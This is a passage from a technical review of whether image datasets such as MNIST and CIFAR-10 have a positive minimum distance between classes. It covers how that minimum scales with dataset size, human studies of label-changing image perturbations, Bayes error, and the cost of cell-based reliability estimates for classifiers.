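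Near-copies could produce much of the drop in minimum distance between classes when labels are randomized. Two versions of one photograph are very close together and normally have the same label, so they do not affect the minimum under the original labels. If random labeling gives them different labels, the minimum falls close to zero. Yang and colleagues note that Restricted ImageNet contains repeated images, which accounts for its random-label minimum of 0.000. A drop caused by near-copies is not evidence that the original classes are far apart.

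The mean distances are less sensitive to a few copies, and they change little when the labels are randomized. For CIFAR-10 the mean is 0.479 with the original labels and 0.476 with random ones, a difference of less than 1%. The difference is 1–2% for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, and about 9% for MNIST. So in the three photographic datasets, a typical image is only slightly farther from the nearest image of another class than from the nearest image of any class.

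Park and colleagues tested this more directly by giving each test image the label of the closest training image and counting how often the label was correct. In L-infinity distance, it was correct for 78.9% of MNIST images, 18.2% of CIFAR-10 images and 11.3% of STL-10 images. Each dataset has ten classes, so guessing would be correct about 10% of the time. (The table in the body of their paper lists error rates, such as 81.77 for CIFAR-10, under the heading "accuracy". The appendix reports them correctly.) The training image closest to a CIFAR-10 test image in L-infinity distance therefore usually belongs to a different class, even though the dataset is r-separated.

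They also found that the largest distance between two images of the same class was 1.0, the maximum possible, in every class of the five datasets they studied. They argue from this that separation is not enough for accuracy, which is sound, and that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the images after all, which does not follow. The farthest pair in a class may have little bearing on classification. In Euclidean distance, some MNIST digits of the same class are 16 apart and some of different classes are only 2.4 apart, yet giving each digit the label of its nearest neighbor is right 96.9% of the time. The failure of this one method also does not rule out a better classifier that is both accurate and robust.

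Park and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and compared images by the values in its last layer before the output. The smallest L-infinity distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.019, compared with 0.220 for pixels. The two scales differ, but the network's figure is still smaller after dividing each by the largest distance within a class, at about 0.05 compared with 0.22 for pixels. By this measure, the network separates the classes less well than the raw pixels do. Yet copying the label of the nearest image was right 92.5% of the time in the network and 18.2% in pixel space.

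A large minimum distance between classes is therefore weak evidence that the classes are distinct. It is still enough for the cell rule, which depends only on the distance. However, a new application may not have similar distances. If the distances come mainly from contrast and fine detail, a camera that produces dim or blurred images could give a much smaller D for the same objects. This is a particular concern for underwater robots, one of the applications of the reliability model.

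### Results in other distances

Park and colleagues repeated their measurements with three other distances. L0 counts the pixel values that differ, L1 adds up the sizes of the differences, and L2 is Euclidean distance. The table shows the train-train minima and how often a test image's nearest training image has the same label.

| Distance | MNIST minimum | MNIST nearest label correct | CIFAR-10 minimum | CIFAR-10 nearest label correct |
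|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 44 | 82.2% | 816 | 27.1% |
| L1 | 14.6 | 96.3% | 65.9 | 39.6% |
| L2 | 2.40 | 96.9% | 2.83 | 35.5% |
| L-infinity | 0.737 | 78.9% | 0.211 | 18.2% |

Which dataset looks better separated depends on the distance used. MNIST's minimum separation is three and a half times that of CIFAR-10 in L-infinity distance, but the two are similar in L2, and CIFAR-10's is much larger in L1. This is partly because a CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many values to add up. For both datasets, the nearest image predicts class least accurately when distance is measured in L-infinity.

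An L1 distance of 65.9 between two CIFAR-10 images with different labels, spread over 3,072 values, is an average difference of only about 0.02, or between 5 and 6 brightness levels out of 255. The two images must still differ by at least 54 levels in at least one pixel value, because no pair with different labels is closer than that in L-infinity distance.

Some researchers measure separation by finding the attack size at which some errors become unavoidable. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) considers two classes at a time and draws a Euclidean ball around each of 5,000 training images. The minimum possible loss rises visibly above zero as balls from different classes begin to overlap, at a radius of about 3.0 for MNIST and 4.0 for CIFAR-10. These radii correspond to distances between images of roughly 6 and 8, which are much larger than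 the L2 minima in the table because the table covers all pairs of classes and far more images.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this kind of calculation to several classes at once, using 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. The unavoidable risk grows with the size of the attack, and the shape of the risk curve depends on whether distance is Euclidean or L-infinity. Two hundred images are too few to estimate the minimum distance for MNIST, but the curve shows how many images come into conflict as the radius grows, while the minimum distance gives only the radius at which the first pair conflicts.

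Theoretical work still assumes that classes are separated. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), on defending image classifiers against attack, assumes that the classes are disconnected, with a minimum distance c between them. The derivation mostly uses Euclidean geometry. According to the paper, similar results should hold for other distances, but with different bounds. Applying the Euclidean version to CIFAR-10 would require the minimum Euclidean distance of 2.83 rather than the better-known 0.212.

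## Estimating the true separation from a finite dataset

The minimum distances measured in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the other datasets come from finite collections of images. But a reliability model needs D, the minimum distance over every input that can occur, including inputs nobody has collected yet.

### Why the measured minimum errs on the unsafe side

The measured minimum is the smallest distance between any two images in the dataset with different labels. Adding an image adds pairs to compare and removes none, so the minimum can only fall or stay the same. If the labels are correct, every pair compared could also occur in use, so the measured minimum is never below D. An analyst who treats it as D will tend to make the cells too wide, and some of them may then contain two classes. Wrong labels can instead make the measured minimum too small, as with the SVHN image that appears once labeled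 "one" and once labeled "five".

A non-zero minimum distance between classes in a finite dataset is weak evidence that the underlying classes are separated, because every finite dataset has one unless identical points have different labels. *OCCAM* supports its assumption of well-separated classes by showing non-zero distances between Tiny ImageNet classes, measured on features from several neural networks. Random labels would also give non-zero distances, provided no two images had identical features.

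Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all possible inputs, while their measurements cover only the collected ones. They allow that the classes might come close together in unlimited data, but argue that such images are too rare to appear in the test sets. To estimate how rare, suppose that n + 1 images are drawn independently from the same source. Each image is equally likely to belong to the closest pair with different labels, so the chance that the last one does, and so sets a new minimum, is 2/(n + 1). After the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, this chance is about 1 in 25,000. That is rare for a test set of 10,000 images, but four times as common as errors at a rate of one in 100,000.

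By the same reasoning, doubling a dataset lowers the minimum about three times in four, because both members of the closest pair fall in the original half only a quarter of the time. Ties between distances make both figures slightly lower. This holds whether or not the classes have a gap between them, but the two cases differ in how far the minimum falls each time.

The test-train minimum is larger than the train-train minimum in all four of Yang and colleagues' datasets, but this could easily have arisen by chance. If every pair were equally likely to be the closest, the closest pair would lie within the training set about 75% of the time for MNIST, 71% for CIFAR-10, 58% for SVHN and 93% for Restricted ImageNet. The test-train minimum would then be larger in all four datasets nearly 30% of the time. For CIFAR-10 with random labels, the test-train minimum is the smaller of the two.

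### How the minimum shrinks when classes touch

Suppose two classes meet along a smooth boundary in d dimensions, with no gap between them and inputs on both sides. We can derive the size of the measured minimum for n data points in four steps.

1. Two points with different labels can be less than s apart only if each lies within s of the boundary. The probability that a given point does so is proportional to s.
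2. The other point must then lie within s of the first one, on the far side of the boundary. The volume of that region is proportional to s<sup>d</sup>.
3. A random pair therefore has different labels and a distance below s with probability proportional to s<sup>d+1</sup>. There are about n²/2 pairs, so the expected number of such close pairs is proportional to n²s<sup>d+1</sup>.
4. The minimum is roughly the value of s at which the expected number reaches one, which gives

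$$s_{\min} \propto n^{-2/(d+1)} .$$

In two dimensions the exponent is −2/3, so the minimum shrinks by a factor of about 1.6 when the dataset doubles and about 4.6 when it grows tenfold.

If there is a gap, the minimum levels off at D instead. For example, in a square where an empty vertical strip of width D separates red from green, a red and a green point can be within D + s of each other in L-infinity distance only if both lie within s of the strip. The expected number of such pairs is proportional to n²s², so the excess over D shrinks as 1/n.

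The two-dimensional running example has 4,674 data points. If the points are evenly spread and the border is straight with length 1, these formulas give n²s³ as the expected number of red-green pairs closer than s. Zhao and colleagues report a minimum distance of 0.004013, for which the expected number is 1.4. The chance of finding no closer pair is then about 24%, so touching classes could easily produce that minimum. Siedel and colleagues give the minimum as 0.008026, for which the expected number is 11. The chance of finding no closer pair would then be about 1 in 80,000, which would be strong evidence of a real gap. Whether these data are evidence of a gap therefore depends on which minimum is correct, and the factor-of-two difference between the papers is unresolved. The calculation is rough, because the points are not evenly spread and the border may not be straight.

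The minimum distances reported for the sparse and dense synthetic datasets, 0.004392 and 0.002001, differ by a factor of 2.2, whether or not Zhao and colleagues halved them. If both datasets came from the same touching classes, the dense one would need about 3.3 times as many points to produce this ratio. The datasets may have different class borders, so the comparison is only suggestive. However, Dong and colleagues attribute the smaller distance to the denser data. If they are right, the measured distance depends on the amount of data, and at least one of the two distances is well above D.

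### What this implies for images

For images, d in the formula is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways the images can vary. For MNIST, the calculations below use the estimate of about 10 that Li and colleagues cite. For CIFAR-10, they use 16, the number of values to which Dong and colleagues' autoencoder compresses each image. That number is a design choice, not an estimate of intrinsic dimension, so the CIFAR-10 results are only illustrative.

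| Dimension d | Fall in the minimum when the data double | Data needed to halve the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 2.8 times as much |
| 10 | 12% | 45 times as much |
| 16 | 8% | 360 times as much |
| 30 | 4% | 46,000 times as much |

In high dimensions, the observed minimum distance between classes hardly falls as the dataset grows, even when the true separation is zero, so a stable minimum is poor evidence of a gap. When Siedel and colleagues added the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to the training set, the minimum stayed at 54 brightness levels. If the classes touched, the minimum would have fallen by only about 2%, or one level, with d = 16. The result is therefore consistent with both touching and separated classes.

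The full CIFAR-10 and MNIST training sets allow a more informative comparison because they are five and six times as large as the samples of 10,000 images that Risse and colleagues used. The CIFAR-10 minimum is 21% lower in the larger set (0.212 against 0.27), and the formula for touching classes predicts 17%. The MNIST minimum is 16% lower (0.737 against 0.88), and the formula predicts 28%. Two sample sizes are too few to establish whether the classes touch, especially as the two research groups removed different images and a single minimum can easily vary by 7% or more by chance. But there is no sign that either minimum had levelled off by 10,000 images.

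The CIFAR-10 cells in the reliability model are 0.200 wide, only 6% below the measured minimum. With d = 16 and touching classes, the expected minimum would drop below 0.200 at about 80,000 images, and the training set has 50,000. This extrapolation should not be taken literally, because the formula describes distances that are small compared with the spread of the data, and 0.2 is not very small on a scale that ends at 1. The formula is even less trustworthy for MNIST, where the minimum is 0.737.

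### Why the density estimate leaves no room for a gap

In the running example, we can prove without any measurements that D is zero under the estimated operational profile, because the Gaussian bumps are positive everywhere and every point in the square is either red or green.

If a red point and a green point are 0.8 apart, the midpoint between them is either red or green. Pairing it with the endpoint of the other colour gives a red point and a green point 0.4 apart. Repeating the step gives pairs 0.2 apart, then 0.1, and after eight steps the points are about 0.003 apart, which is less than the cell width of 0.004. The halving can continue forever, so no positive distance separates the colours, and D is zero.

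In mathematical terms, the square is connected, so two non-empty closed regions that together cover it cannot be a positive distance apart. The argument does not depend on the shape of the border or the arrangement of the colours.

The density estimate and a positive r therefore cannot both be exactly true. Either the colours touch and r is zero, or the real profile has an empty strip between the colours and the density estimate wrongly gives it some probability. In the second case, the error would matter even though the strip is narrow. A strip 0.004 wide along a border of length 1 carries a probability of about 0.004 at average density, which is almost as large as the reported pmi of 0.0049.

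The image version of the model has a similar problem. Its Gaussian bumps lie in the autoencoder's compressed space and are also positive everywhere. The decoder, which turns compressed lists of numbers back into images, is continuous, so gradually changing the list for a "4" into the list for a "9" also changes the image gradually. If every image along the way had one correct digit, the halving argument would again give a D of zero.

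r-separation can still hold for images, because a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 may have no correct label, and the assumption compares only inputs that have one. But the estimated profile then gives some probability to images for which "misclassified" has no clear meaning, and pmi is undefined for that part of the profile.

### Tests that could tell a gap from sparse data

An analyst can recompute the minimum on random subsets of increasing size, averaging over many subsets at each size, and plot the results on logarithmic axes. Touching classes should give a straight line with slope −2/(d + 1), while a gap should make the line flatten. The test works well for two-dimensional data, where going from 500 to 4,000 points should divide the minimum by 4 if the classes touch. With d = 16, the same eightfold increase lowers it by only 22%, which would be difficult to tell from a gradual flattening.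 The test also cannot detect a gap much narrower than the typical spacing of the data near the border.

Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples*, ran a related subsampling test. They measured how far each CIFAR-100 image lies from its neighbours in the same class, using a trained network's internal features instead of pixels, and fitted a distribution to the largest of these distances. As they varied the share of training images, the distribution's shape and spread stayed nearly constant, but its location shifted. This supports the stability of their fits, which they use to reject unusual inputs. It gives little information about D, which depends on the smallest distances between classes.

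Extreme-value statistics offers a more direct approach. This branch of statistics describes the largest or smallest values in big samples, which tend towards a few standard forms whatever the original distribution. Distances cannot be negative, and for smallest values with a lower limit the usual form is a Weibull distribution,

$$P(\text{distance} > u) = e^{-A(u-u_0)^{\alpha}} \quad \text{for } u \ge u_0 .$$

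Here A sets the scale, α sets the shape, and u<sub>0</sub> is the endpoint, the smallest possible distance. When the curve is fitted to the distances between classes, u<sub>0</sub> is an estimate of D. The scaling argument above is a special case for touching classes, where the minimum over all pairs follows this curve with u<sub>0</sub> = 0 and α = d + 1.

Researchers have used parts of this method for other purposes. *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances* (2021) finds that, after rescaling, the probability that the closest of L samples is farther than r from a fixed point is e<sup>−Lr<sup>d</sup></sup>. *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018) defines the margin distance of a point as half the distance to the nearest point of another class, so the smallest margin distance in a dataset is the measured r. *The Extreme Value Machine* (2015) fits a Weibull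 distribution around each training point to that point's smallest margin distances. These two papers use the fitted curves to decide whether a new input belongs to a known class, which does not require knowing whether the endpoint is above zero.

*PRIVET* (Szatkownik, Decelle and colleagues, 2025), a method for detecting when a generative model has copied its training data, provides the most relevant check of such fits. It fits extreme-value curves to the distances between training examples and their nearest neighbours, and the paper compares these curves with distances from held-out examples. The curves matched the data well within the range used for fitting, but some deviated when extrapolated to smaller distances, most of all for datasets of celebrity faces and human genomes. Across ten random splits, the fits also varied most at the smallest distances, which are the ones an estimate of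 D depends on.

The Weibull fits cannot show whether there is a gap between classes, because they do not separate the data by class and they fix the endpoint u<sub>0</sub> at zero. An analyst could adapt the method by using only pairs with different labels and estimating u<sub>0</sub> from the data, but in high dimensions the estimate would probably be imprecise. With α = 17, which corresponds to d = 16, almost no distances fall near the endpoint, and a curve with u<sub>0</sub> = 0 looks much like one with a positive u<sub>0</sub> and a smaller α. The pairs are also not independent, because one unusual image can be close to many images of another class.

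Atienza and colleagues define an extreme-value model for the minimum distance between two classes, and use it to derive how large a perturbation must be to escape their rejection test. This model too applies to a network's internal features. To convert a gap between classes in feature space into a cell width in pixel space, the analyst also needs to know how strongly the network can magnify small pixel changes.

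### The case for a positive r

Zhao and colleagues defend the assumption because, like Dong and colleagues, they believe that any real task whose inputs have "physical meanings" has a stable radius. The radius varies between tasks, and they suggest that a smaller one indicates a harder task. Both groups concede that r is hard to estimate, whether in pixel space or in compressed space, and that the best available method is to measure it on existing data. Dong and colleagues attribute errors in the estimate to noise and to datasets that are too small. Both groups propose updating the estimate during operation, but they formally assume that existing data are sufficient to estimate r.

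The separation r measures distances between images, and very different objects can produce similar images. This weakens the defence, which has some intuitive force because no continuous series of living animals leads from a cat to a dog. Reducing the brightness of two photographs to a tenth also reduces the distance between them to a tenth, so images of a cat and a dog that were 0.4 apart end up 0.04 apart. If scenes can be arbitrarily dark and the labels remain correct, no positive r covers all of them. Setting a minimum light level would rule out this particular problem, but r would then depend on the stated conditions of use as well as on the objects.

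For digital images, a weak version of the claim is true almost by definition. Pixel values are multiples of 1/255, so two different images are always at least 1/255 (about 0.0039) apart. If no image has two correct labels, D is at least that large. But a cell narrower than that contains only one digital image, so an analyst can't use its label to infer anything about other images. The reliability model needs an r large enough for cells to hold many images, and physical meaning alone does not guarantee that.

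Some tasks with meaningful inputs do not satisfy even the weak version. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) counts how many examples must be removed from each of 13 datasets to separate the classes by even a tiny distance. Eight datasets need no removals. The other five contain nearly identical examples with different labels, mostly because their features are binary. One of them, "adult", would require removing about 12% of its 32,561 records. These records describe real people, but 36 binary features leave out too much to determine the label. Blurred or low-resolution images can lose information in the same way.

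The idea that a small r marks a difficult task also fits poorly with the two synthetic datasets. The dense one has less than half the measured separation of the sparse one, but the classifier's test error is 0.8% on the dense dataset and 8.0% on the sparse one. More data probably explains both differences, since it improves the classifier and reveals closer pairs.

Dong and colleagues chose a ball radius of 0.06 for their simulated underwater robot, based on an estimate of r. Before estimating r, they removed every image with more than one label. The estimate therefore describes only scenes with one labelled object, but the robot's camera may also record a pipe and a gas tank together.

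## Whether the correct label stays constant within the radius

Dong and colleagues call the ground truth r-stable when the correct label stays the same throughout the ball around each image. Even an exact value of D would not establish this. The best evidence on whether it holds comes from studies in which people labelled altered MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Altered digits in MNIST

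In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues looked for small changes that make people read one digit as another. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues extended the experiment to a larger bound and added hand-drawn changes.

The automated method has three steps.

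1. Take a test digit and choose a different digit as the target. For a 1, the target is a 7 or a 4.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize training images of the target digit, within limits that should keep them readable, and select the version closest to the test digit.
3. Move each pixel of the test digit towards that version, by no more than the bound.

MNIST digits are white on black, so with a bound of 0.3 a black pixel can brighten to 0.3 and a white one can fade to 0.7. The result is a slightly faded original with faint strokes of the target digit added. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound.

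Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues call a change successful if at least 70% of the people gave the altered digit the same new label.

| L-infinity bound | Method | Digits that changed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automated | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automated | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

Careless labelling does not explain these results. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

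The bound of 0.3 is the ball radius that Dong and colleagues use for MNIST. It is below the measured r of 0.369, so balls around digits of different classes do not overlap. Yet around a fifth of the digits have an image within that radius that people read as a different digit. MNIST is therefore r-separated as far as anyone has measured, but its labels are not stable at a radius of 0.3. The 88% figure is for a bound of 0.4, which is larger than r, so it is not evidence against the model's chosen radius, but it shows that the radius could not be raised much above 0.3 without many more labels changing.

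The figure of 21% may be slightly too high. Jacobsen and colleagues give it in a table, but they write in the text that people agreed on a new label for 14 of the 100 digits and on the original label for 74. The table probably includes every digit whose most common answer was new, whether or not 70% of people agreed. The figure could also be too low, because a label-changing image may exist even when a search fails to find one. At 0.4, the researcher working by hand succeeded more than twice as often as the automated method.

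Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others and warned that a single radius may not suit a whole dataset.

A classifier can ignore changes that alter the correct label. Jacobsen and colleagues describe one that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. If the original pixels are all close to 0 or 1, no change of 0.3 affects the rounded image, so the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the ball. The reliability model would record no errors there, even at points where people see a different digit.

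Tramèr and colleagues found the same problem in a network whose developers had proved that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits altered automatically at that bound, the network's output matched the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original image's label is correct throughout the ball.

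Training for robustness can make a classifier more likely to miss changes in the correct label. Among digits that people judged to have changed label at a bound of 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people on 33%, and a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 agreed on none. A very low error rate in large cells may therefore mean that a classifier has learned to ignore changes that alter the correct label.

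### Attacked photographs in CIFAR-10

For CIFAR-10, the most detailed human test used much smaller changes. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that set a record for robust accuracy that year. It correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a radius of 8/255 (0.031).

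Three members of the research team then labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, and labelled the originals afterwards. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, also labelled the attacked versions. The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers gave its original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

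By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the 10,000-image test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class. The others showed no clear object. Assuming people would label the remaining 7,371 attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%.

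The count of 727 is approximate. The images were judged by three members of the research team, not an independent panel. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered photographs, so some of the invalid images may have been unclear before the attack. But the count could understate how many labels can change, because the attack was designed to fool the network rather than people, and nobody checked the images that the network got right.

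Dong and colleagues use a cell radius of 0.100 for CIFAR-10, which is more than three times this attack radius, so a ball of that size contains every image that the attack could have produced and many more. The table compares the cell radius with other sizes of change, including three results from other researchers that Tramèr and colleagues cite.

| Size of change | In brightness levels | Significance |
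|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 8 | About 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 test images no longer clearly show their original label |
| 0.063 | 16 | A cat in ImageNet can take on the appearance of a shower curtain |
| 0.098 | 25 | Changes can reliably fool people labelling CIFAR-10 images |
| 0.100 | 25.5 | Cell radius in the reliability model |
| 0.106 | 27 | Measured r for CIFAR-10 |
| 0.125 | 32 | Changes can gradually turn one CIFAR-10 class into another |

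As with MNIST, people see labels change at distances below the measured r.

### Images with disputed labels

Some photographs have no agreed label even before anyone alters them. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a picture that looks like a cat but could be the back of a dog. It also cites CIFAR-10H, a set of new human labels for CIFAR-10 images, in which people disagreed about more than a third of them.

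A disagreement can be as small as one person's slip, so the share of disputed images says little about how uncertain the labels are. A better measure is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve. If an image has several possible labels, the best a classifier can do is choose the most probable one, so

$$\text{Bayes error} = \text{average over inputs of } \bigl(1 - \text{probability of the most likely label}\bigr).$$

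An image that is a cat with probability 0.98 adds 0.02 to the average, while one equally likely to be a cat or a dog adds 0.5. Zhang and Sun report Bayes errors of 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. A third of the images are in dispute, so errors this low suggest that one label usually has a large majority.

Even so, a few percent is far too high for a reliability claim of one error in 100,000. If an assessor treats the label as uncertain, no classifier can have a pmi below the Bayes error. To claim anything lower, the assessor has to decide how to score disputed images, for instance by taking the majority label as correct or accepting any label that enough people chose.

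Yang and colleagues consider the problem minor for benchmarks. They accept that some dogs may look like cats, but argue that standard datasets are "quite clean" and mostly do not contain such images. The near-unanimous labels for unaltered MNIST digits support this claim, and CIFAR-10H supports it less. They also warn that a focus on curated benchmarks "may lead to a false sense of security", because tasks such as driving are much more complicated.

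The classes may look so well separated partly because of curation. Tramèr and colleagues note that MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and argue that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain the altered digits they made. If so, Yang and colleagues can be right about the distances between dataset images even though people see the label change for images that lie between them.

### Whether overlapping classes limit robust accuracy

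Zhang and Sun argue that uncertain labels also limit how robust any classifier can be. A robust classifier has to apply each input's label to the whole ball around it. They represent this with a convolution, which spreads each class's probability evenly over the balls around its inputs, and prove that this never lowers the Bayes error. On Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, a radius of 0.15 raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. On Chan, another synthetic dataset, it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%.

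The limit depends on whether there is a gap between the classes, which a finite dataset cannot establish. Suppose inputs lie on a line, with one class spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 1 to 2. A classifier that changes its label at 1 is always right. But with a ball radius of 0.15, every input between 0.85 and 1.15 has points of both classes in its ball, and no classifier can be correct throughout the ball for more than 85% of inputs. If the second class starts at 1.4 instead, the balls of the two classes do not overlap, and a classifier can reach 100%.

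Certified robust accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier is proven to give the correct label throughout the ball. Zhang and Sun calculate that it cannot exceed 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255. The best published result they cite, from 2023, is 62.84%.

Two results cast doubt on whether 67.49% is a firm limit. The network of Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% at a radius four times as large, and a network that is correct throughout a ball is also correct throughout any smaller ball with the same centre. This result does not strictly contradict the limit, because an attack can miss errors that a proof would rule out. But if the limit held for the test set, AutoAttack must have missed errors on at least 6% of the images. A network that Yang and colleagues trained on the test images also withstood attack at 0.031 on nearly all of them.

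The limit also depends on an estimate of how each class is distributed. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which can make the estimated distributions overlap even if the real ones do not. They reply to Yang and colleagues that photography and compression always lose some information, so some uncertainty is inevitable. That is a good reason to expect a Bayes error above zero, but it does not support a particular figure for robust accuracy.

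Zhang and Sun also derive a stricter limit, which treats a classifier as failing on any input whose label is at all uncertain. On CIFAR-10H, this would cap robust accuracy below two thirds even on unaltered images. A classifier that always gave the majority label would be right far more often.

### Existence and probability

The best defence of the reliability model is that it estimates an average error rate, so not every point in a ball has to keep its label. A label change affects the estimate only in proportion to its probability. The statistical measure of robustness that Zhao describes weights a classifier's errors in the same way.

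A worst-case test and an average can produce very different results. On Moons, Zhang and Sun's robustly trained network classified 89.66% of inputs correctly. They also sampled many neighbours of each input and compared the network's prediction with each neighbour's own label. The share of inputs with no errors among their neighbours was below one in ten million, because the classes overlap and a large enough sample nearly always includes a neighbour with the other label.

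To see what this means for a cell, let p be the probability that a random point in it has a different correct label from its centre. Using the centre's label everywhere can change the score only at those points, so

$$|\lambda_{\text{measured}} - \lambda_{\text{true}}| \le p .$$

If the probability p that an input drawn from the cell has a different correct label from the one assigned to the cell is one in a million, then treating the label as constant changes the cell's error rate by at most one in a million. This holds even if such inputs are easy to find by searching.

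For uniform random noise, there is a good reason to expect p to be small. Suppose that a label changes when all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by the full radius ε in one particular pattern of increases and decreases. Random noise moves each value independently by an amount between −ε and ε, and most of these movements cancel out when we average them along the pattern. The average has a standard deviation of

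$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3 \times 3072}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{96} .$$

Random noise has less than a one in a billion billion chance of moving the image even a tenth of the way along the pattern. p for the whole ball could be larger because there may be very many label-changing patterns, but the calculation shows why a deliberate search finds images that random sampling almost never would.

Some evidence supports this. Tramèr and colleagues note that a change can make a cat look like a shower curtain, while random noise of the same size has no visible meaning. Siedel and colleagues' noise-trained network also correctly classified most CIFAR-10 test images with random noise of up to r, so the noise leaves most of the information about the label intact.

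However, none of the three human studies showed people random noise, so p remains unmeasured. If people saw no label change in 300 random samples, the 95% upper limit on p would be about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such samples, and the reason for using cells was to avoid that much human labelling.

The defence is also weaker for formal verification, which Dong and colleagues suggest as an alternative to random sampling. A verifier can prove that a classifier's output is constant in a region, and the reliability model then counts the whole region as free of errors. This is a reasonable approximation for an average if p is tiny. But constant output does not prove that the region contains no misclassified inputs, as the MNIST network with the 87% guarantee shows.

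### Whether inputs in a cell are uniformly spread

The argument from probability and both versions of the reliability model assume that inputs are spread uniformly within a cell. Strictly, a cell's error rate should weight each input according to the operational profile, which may not be uniform even over such a small region.

Zhao and colleagues present the assumption as a conjecture. They reason that inputs so close together differ only by noise, which a uniform distribution can represent. But they acknowledge that natural variation, such as changes in lighting, has its own distribution, and that a safety case would have to justify treating it as uniform. They list the distribution of inputs within a small region as one of the unsolved problems in assessing reliability.

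If a passing cloud lowers every pixel value by 0.05, the new image is still well within a ball of radius 0.1. A uniform sample would almost never include such an image, because the average brightness of the random samples varies by only about 0.001, by the calculation above. Uniform sampling therefore gives almost no weight to ordinary changes in brightness, for the same reason that it gives almost none to label-changing patterns, although a camera outdoors will record changes in brightness all the time.

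This could bias the estimated error rate in either direction. A classifier might handle independent noise in every pixel but fail when the whole picture darkens. Or it might fail on noise that no camera produces, which could be one reason the estimated pmi for CIFAR-10 is so much higher than the test error. Existing images are too far apart to show the direction of the bias. A typical CIFAR-10 image is nearly 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, so most balls of radius 0.1 contain no other photograph to show how real inputs vary.

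If r-separation holds, using the real distribution would help with label changes. Two inputs that can both occur in a cell narrower than D must have the same label, so p would be zero by definition. The altered digits would not matter as long as nothing like them ever reaches the classifier, which is plausible for MNIST itself. But a machine that reads handwritten forms might receive digits written with a failing pen or marked by ink showing through from the other side. A faint stroke across the top of an open 4 can make it look like a 9, and if the stroke is no brighter than 0.3, both images can lie in the same ball. Inputs that change the label would be uncommon there but not astronomically rare, and D would be smaller than the value measured in MNIST.

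Researchers have only partly moved beyond uniform noise. Zhao's table of methods for estimating probabilistic robustness has 13 entries. Ten add random noise to the input, two use changes such as rotation and translation, and one alters characters in text. Rotation and translation are more realistic but do not fit easily into a cell, because moving a sharp edge by even one pixel can take the image far outside a ball of radius 0.1. Zhao's guide still lists the distribution of perturbations and a "practically meaningful perturbation radius" among the questions an assessor must answer for each application.

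## What small cells cost

A small cell is more likely than a large one to have a single correct label, so the studies of altered digits and photographs favour small cells. But smaller cells are more numerous, which increases the total computing time, and each contains fewer labelled examples. Verifying a single cell can take less time, however, because it is easier to prove that a small cell contains no errors.

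### The number of cells

Each input value runs from 0 to 1, so cells of width w split it into 1/w intervals, rounded up if necessary. A cell combines one interval from each of the d input values. The choices multiply, which gives

$$\text{number of cells} = \left(\frac{1}{w}\right)^{d} .$$

Halving w doubles the number of intervals for every input value, and so multiplies the number of cells by 2<sup>d</sup>.

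In two dimensions, halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells. The running example has 62,500 cells of width 0.004, which take about 42 minutes at the 0.04 seconds per cell that Dong and colleagues report. The dense synthetic dataset has 250,000 cells, each half as wide, which take about 2.8 hours.

An analyst can avoid some of this increase by drawing fewer random points in each cell. If the cells are equally probable, the sampling error in pmi depends mainly on the total number of points, so four times as many cells with a quarter of the points each give about the same precision. This works only while each cell has enough points for a meaningful vote on its label. It also doesn't reduce the computation for the density estimate, which sums kernels over the whole dataset for every cell.

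The grid becomes impractical with far fewer inputs than an image has. Dong and colleagues also assessed CORONET, a hospital tool that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients from 11 inputs. Dividing each input into ten intervals would give 100 billion cells, and evaluating them at 0.04 seconds each would take about 127 years.

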